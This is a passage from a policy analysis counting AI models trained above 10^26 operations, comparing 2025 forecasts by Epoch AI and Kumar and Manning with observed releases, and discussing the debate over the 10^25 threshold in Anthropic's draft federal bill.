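| Z.ai | Similar open-weight models far below | $43 million (2024) | Probably not covered, and not large | High |

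## How the number of covered models has grown and how it was forecast

Outside researchers know of no model released by the end of 2024 that took more than 10^26 operations to train. By November 2026, between three and nine training runs had probably passed that figure, and companies had released as many as 22 named models based on them. Part of that range comes from uncertainty about individual models, but the count also depends heavily on the counting rule.

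### What counts as one model

Models can be counted by training run or by release. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts each new training run above the threshold and excludes versions that the developer later makes by post-training. For example, DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by post-training V3, so Epoch counts the two as one model.

Under the state laws, each release built on a base model above 10^26 operations counts separately, because its total includes the operations used to train the base. A company with one such base model can therefore have to publish several transparency reports.

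Guidelines for the EU AI Act fall between the two rules. According to Epoch, they count a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Grok-3 took an estimated 4.64 × 10^26 operations to train, so a distinct new version would need about another 1.5 × 10^26, which is more than the state threshold of 10^26.

Anthropic has released at least eight versions of Opus since May 2025: 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5. It has not said how many of them have their own base model, so a count of versions could differ widely from a count of base models.

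| Assumption about the base models | Training runs above 10^26 | Versions above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Each version has its own base, and all eight bases are above 10^26 | 8 | 8 |
| Opus 4 to 4.8 share one base, Opus 5 and 5.5 share another, and both bases are above 10^26 | 2 | 8 |
| The same two bases, but the older one took 7 × 10^25, and reinforcement learning for Opus 4.5 brought the total above 10^26 | 1 | 6 |

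In the last case, a count of runs misses Opus 4.5 to 4.8 altogether, although all four would be frontier models under the statutes.

### The count from 2024 to 2026

The count of zero at the end of 2024 covers only released models. OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-4.5 by then, and xAI's 100,000 chips had been running long enough for Grok-3 to pass 10^26 operations. Both models came out in February 2025. If the state laws had been in force in December 2024, both companies would probably have been frontier developers, although neither had yet released a model above the threshold.

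In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) put the number of models above 10^26 operations at two in April 2025. These were presumably GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which was the first model above that threshold in Epoch AI's data. An Epoch AI list with entries up to about mid-2025 has 33 models above 10^25 operations, but only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26.

For later models, the count has to rely on judgments of how likely each is to exceed the threshold. The table groups releases that plausibly share a base model and uses the same grades as the earlier table of model families.

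| Training run | Year of first release | Releases that may share the base | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 2025 | Grok-3, 4, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 | Very likely |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Likely |
| Gemini 3 | 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | Likely |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | Likely |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Likely |
| Claude Mythos | 2026 | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | Very likely |
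| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | Opus 5, 5.5 | Likely |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Very likely |
| Gemini 4 | 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Likely |

A low count includes only the very likely cases, and a high count adds the likely ones. The low count of versions includes Grok 4 and both Mythos models, but not the later Grok models or the Fable models, which may have different bases.

| Released by | Runs, low | Runs, high | Versions, low | Versions, high |
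|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2025 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| November 2026 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 22 |

The true number of runs is probably closer to the high count. If each very likely run has a 95% chance and each likely one 78%, the expected number by November 2026 is 3 × 0.95 + 6 × 0.78, or about 7.5. The evidence doesn't settle whether Gemini 2.5 Pro and Muse Spark exceed the threshold, and giving each a 50% chance would raise the expected number by one. The same calculation gives about four by the end of 2025.

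Even the high count could be too low. It is based on the assumption that developers reused base models within each group, but xAI in particular may have trained new ones. It also excludes internal models and any large training runs by companies that publish little, such as ByteDance or Amazon.

### Two forecasts from 2025

Two groups published forecasts of these numbers about five weeks apart in spring 2025. Their methods differ, but the forecasts are not independent because both used Epoch's database of notable models. Epoch counts a model as notable if it is state of the art, highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or historically important.

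Epoch's projection starts with the largest training run of each year. Three of its six inputs determine how many operations that run takes: the purchase cost of the hardware, the computing speed each dollar buys, and the length of the run. For early 2025, Epoch used about $3 billion of hardware, $24,000 to $48,000 per H100 with its server and networking, and a run of 100 days. With a price of $36,000 per chip and 40% utilization, the calculation is:

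$3 billion ÷ $36,000 ≈ 83,000 chips

83,000 chips × 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second × 0.40 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.8 × 10^26

That is within the likely range for Grok-3. In Epoch's median scenario, the largest run grows to more than 10^29 operations by 2030.

The other three inputs determine how many models come near the largest run:

- the number of notable models released each year;
- the number that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute;
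- the historical distribution of compute, from 2010 to 2024, with each model measured against the largest run of its time.

Epoch adjusts the top of the historical distribution so that it contains the expected number of models near the largest run. It then draws one value at random for each model expected that year and counts how many exceed 10^26 operations.

Under this method, the forecast count accelerates because the threshold stays fixed while the largest training run grows. When the largest run uses 2.8 × 10^26 operations, a model must use more than a third as much compute to pass the threshold, and few do. Once the largest run reaches 10^29, a thousandth as much is enough, and an average notable model passes. The forecast for the early years therefore depends heavily on how many developers compete near the top, but by 2030 that number hardly matters.

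Epoch ran the projection for three scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models above a tenth of the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

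The aggressive scenario deserves little weight for 2030. Epoch calculated that the training runs in this scenario would need about 700 gigawatts of power, while central projections for all AI data centers worldwide are about 100 gigawatts. Epoch calls the scenario plausible but unlikely.

Kumar and Manning, whose study came out of a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, start from the total amount of computing used for AI and divide it among models. Their method has four steps:

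1. Total AI computing grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. Developers use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that.
3. The largest run takes between 5% and 50% of this training compute. At 50%, there is room for at most two runs of that size; at 5%, there is room for twenty.
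4. About 90% of the training compute goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest, about 9% to models in the next factor of ten, and so on. The simulation draws models of each size until it has used up the compute for that group.

The simulation was run 1,000 times. Epoch gives its totals for the start of a year, so the table lists them under the end of the previous year.

| By the end of | Kumar and Manning, median | 90% interval | Epoch, median |
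|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | 3–11 | about 10 |
| 2026 | 24 | 12–38 | about 30 |
| 2027 | 47 | 27–81 | about 80 |
| 2028 | 81 | 45–148 | – |
| 2029 | – | – | 235 |

Both groups tested their methods on past data, but Epoch's test was harder. Epoch used only data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024, and its predictions were off by an average of five models at each of four thresholds. That is a large error when the expected total is only ten. Kumar and Manning found that their 90% intervals contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023. But they had fitted the simulation to data from 2017 to 2023, so the test gives little evidence of how well it predicts years outside that data.

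### How the forecasts have done

The forecasts look too high so far. The high count of four runs by the end of 2025 is within Kumar and Manning's interval but well below both medians. With a few weeks left in 2026, the high count of nine runs is below Kumar and Manning's interval for the year and slightly below Epoch's conservative scenario. The high count of 22 versions looks much closer to the medians, but Epoch excluded post-trained versions from its forecast, so they can't be used to support that forecast.

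Epoch seems to have misjudged the size of the largest training run more than the number of competitors. Its median scenario assumes that the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. Starting from Grok-3 in February 2025, that rate gives about 5 × 10^27 operations by September 2026. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 7.8 × 10^26 if its run lasted 90 days, and the highest informal estimate for Claude Mythos is about 1.3 × 10^27. Growth was slower partly because developers found they could improve models more cheaply through post-training.

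Epoch's forecast was more accurate for the number of models close to the largest in compute. Its median scenario implies about seven models in 2026 with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. If the largest run uses about 10^27 operations, that cutoff is 10^26, and the high count has five new runs above it in 2026.

Kumar and Manning may have erred by keeping the share of compute that goes to released models at 40% for 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's spending suggests that its final training runs took only about 5% of its compute in 2024. The gap between 40% and 5% might not matter if they calculated their starting total from known training runs. But if the share fell in 2025 and 2026, as companies served more users and ran more experiments, their forecast would be too high. Their forecast for models above 10^27 operations has held up better. It gave a median of two such models by the end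 of 2026, with an interval from zero to five.

Because some estimates are missing, the forecasts could still be right. Epoch's median would be correct if developers had made about 21 more runs above the threshold than the high count includes. Computing capacity gives a rough idea of whether that is possible. If the five largest US developers put 5% of the chips they had at the end of 2025 into final runs, they could perform about 3.8 × 10^27 operations in a year, enough for about 13 runs averaging 3 × 10^26 each. Their capacity grew during 2026, so more runs were possible, but Astra and Mythos alone could have used a large part of the total.

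The evidence seems most consistent with a total of 8 to 15 runs by the end of 2026. Epoch's median forecast would then be two to four times too high, a reasonable result given that the forecast began with a single model. Confirming the total would require the developers' own figures.

### What growth means for a fixed threshold

Kumar and Manning warn that a fixed threshold could strain regulators as the number of models rises. This is less of a problem for the state laws than the forecast suggests, because the laws' main duties fall on companies. All nine runs in the high count came from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. More models have meant more transparency reports from these four companies, but few new companies to supervise. Neither Kumar and Manning nor Epoch forecast the number of developers, which Epoch named as a priority for later research.

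Falling costs could bring more companies over the threshold. Epoch expects the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys to grow by about 30% a year. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations that costs $139 million in 2026 would cost about $49 million in 2030. Many start-ups could afford that, though those with revenue below $500 million would still be exempt from the heavier duties.

More efficient training methods, by contrast, can keep capable models below the threshold. Epoch cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. At those rates, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later by using between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3.1 × 10^25 operations. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more models every year, which is an argument for raising it, and still miss increasingly capable ones, which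 is an argument for lowering it.

One alternative is a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute would include a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a regulator would have to know how much compute the largest run used, which companies don't publish. A developer also couldn't be sure in advance whether the rule covered its model, since a rival's run might move the threshold.

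Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI developers as companies instead of targeting individual models. They argue that a compute test may soon be out of date and that a regulator with the power to update it may struggle to do so. The state laws already partly take this approach, because they combine the compute test with a test of the developer's revenue.

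California's Department of Technology does not appear to have published its first annual review of the law's definitions, which is due by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can act on the department's advice, so any change is likely to be slow. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly privacy committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025).

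SB 53 also requires the department to take account of similar thresholds in federal law, and to follow a federal definition to the extent that it suits the state act's purposes. No such federal law exists, but a draft that became public in October 2026 reportedly uses a much lower threshold.

### The dispute over 10^25

Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had quietly pitched a draft bill on frontier AI safety to members of Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to test their models, disclose the results and accept outside evaluation. It would also let a federal judge halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

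David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, objected to the bill's reach in a post on X, asking, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. A month earlier, he had argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and did not need evaluators to police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier" (Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026).

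The 10^25 figure for the bill is very probably right. 24/7 Wall St. reports it, and it matches the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals.

The framework, however, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It is less certain that the bill has the revenue or spending condition, because the law firm Baker Botts' summary of the bill mentions those amounts only as part of the framework (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)).

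Sacks is right about compute. GPT-4 probably passed 10^25 operations in 2022 or 2023, and Grok 4 used about fifty times that amount. At the prices used above, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. Kumar and Manning expected 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026, about three times as many as they expected above 10^26. The models on Epoch's list come from 12 developers, including the start-ups Mistral, Inflection AI and Zhipu, and the oil company Aramco. A bill with no condition besides compute would cover companies that few people would call frontier developers.

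The framework's second condition would exclude most of those companies. Mistral earned less than $500 million in 2025, and Zhipu far less. The framework counts only revenue from AI, so Aramco's oil sales would be left out, whereas California's law would include all of Aramco's revenue if the company trained a model above 10^26 operations. "Most of Silicon Valley" also looks like an exaggeration, because a company that builds products on other developers' models would not meet the compute condition.

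The word "eventually" is easier to defend. Mistral expected revenue above €1 billion in 2026, and Epoch estimates that the company used more than 10^25 operations to train a model released in 2024. If both figures are right, the framework could soon cover Mistral, although the company has probably never trained a model near 10^26. The spending condition would also cover a laboratory with almost no sales once it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. Safe Superintelligence has raised enough to do that, but the state laws would exempt it from their heavier duties.

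Anthropic argues for the lower threshold on the basis of danger rather than rank. It set the thresholds in its framework using its current understanding of the training that potentially dangerous models require. It adds that the compute required may fall, in which case a test of capabilities might work better. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it accepted 10^26 as a starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. The estimates of training efficiency support that concern, since 10^25 operations is within the estimated range that might be needed in 2026 to match a 10^26 model from 2024, but they don't show that a model at either level is dangerous.

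Sacks has also accused Anthropic of seeking rules that protect it from competition. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei replied in August 2026, before the draft became public, that the company tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". The revenue and spending conditions fit that description and make the accusation easier to answer, because they exempt smaller rivals.

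Critics who want stricter rules have focused on parts of the bill other than the compute threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a defense by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. The four main criticisms Cimino identifies concern the override of state laws, the power to block models, the level of harm that triggers action, and whether the draft reflects the incidents of summer 2026.

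Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill's rulemaking provisions "almost nonexistent", as quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Under Anthropic's framework, a government agency would review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year. If the bill gives no agency the power to change them, its 10^25 threshold could become as hard to adjust as California's 10^26 threshold. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which used a 10^26 threshold, would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition but required Congress to approve it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

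The choice of federal threshold could also affect the state laws. Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's bill would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are among the main duties that now depend on the 10^26 threshold. Cimino said that Anthropic would revise this part of the draft to make clear that states keep an important role. If Congress enacted the override as first written, developers would have to use the federal threshold to tell whether those duties applied to their models, even if the state definitions stayed the same.
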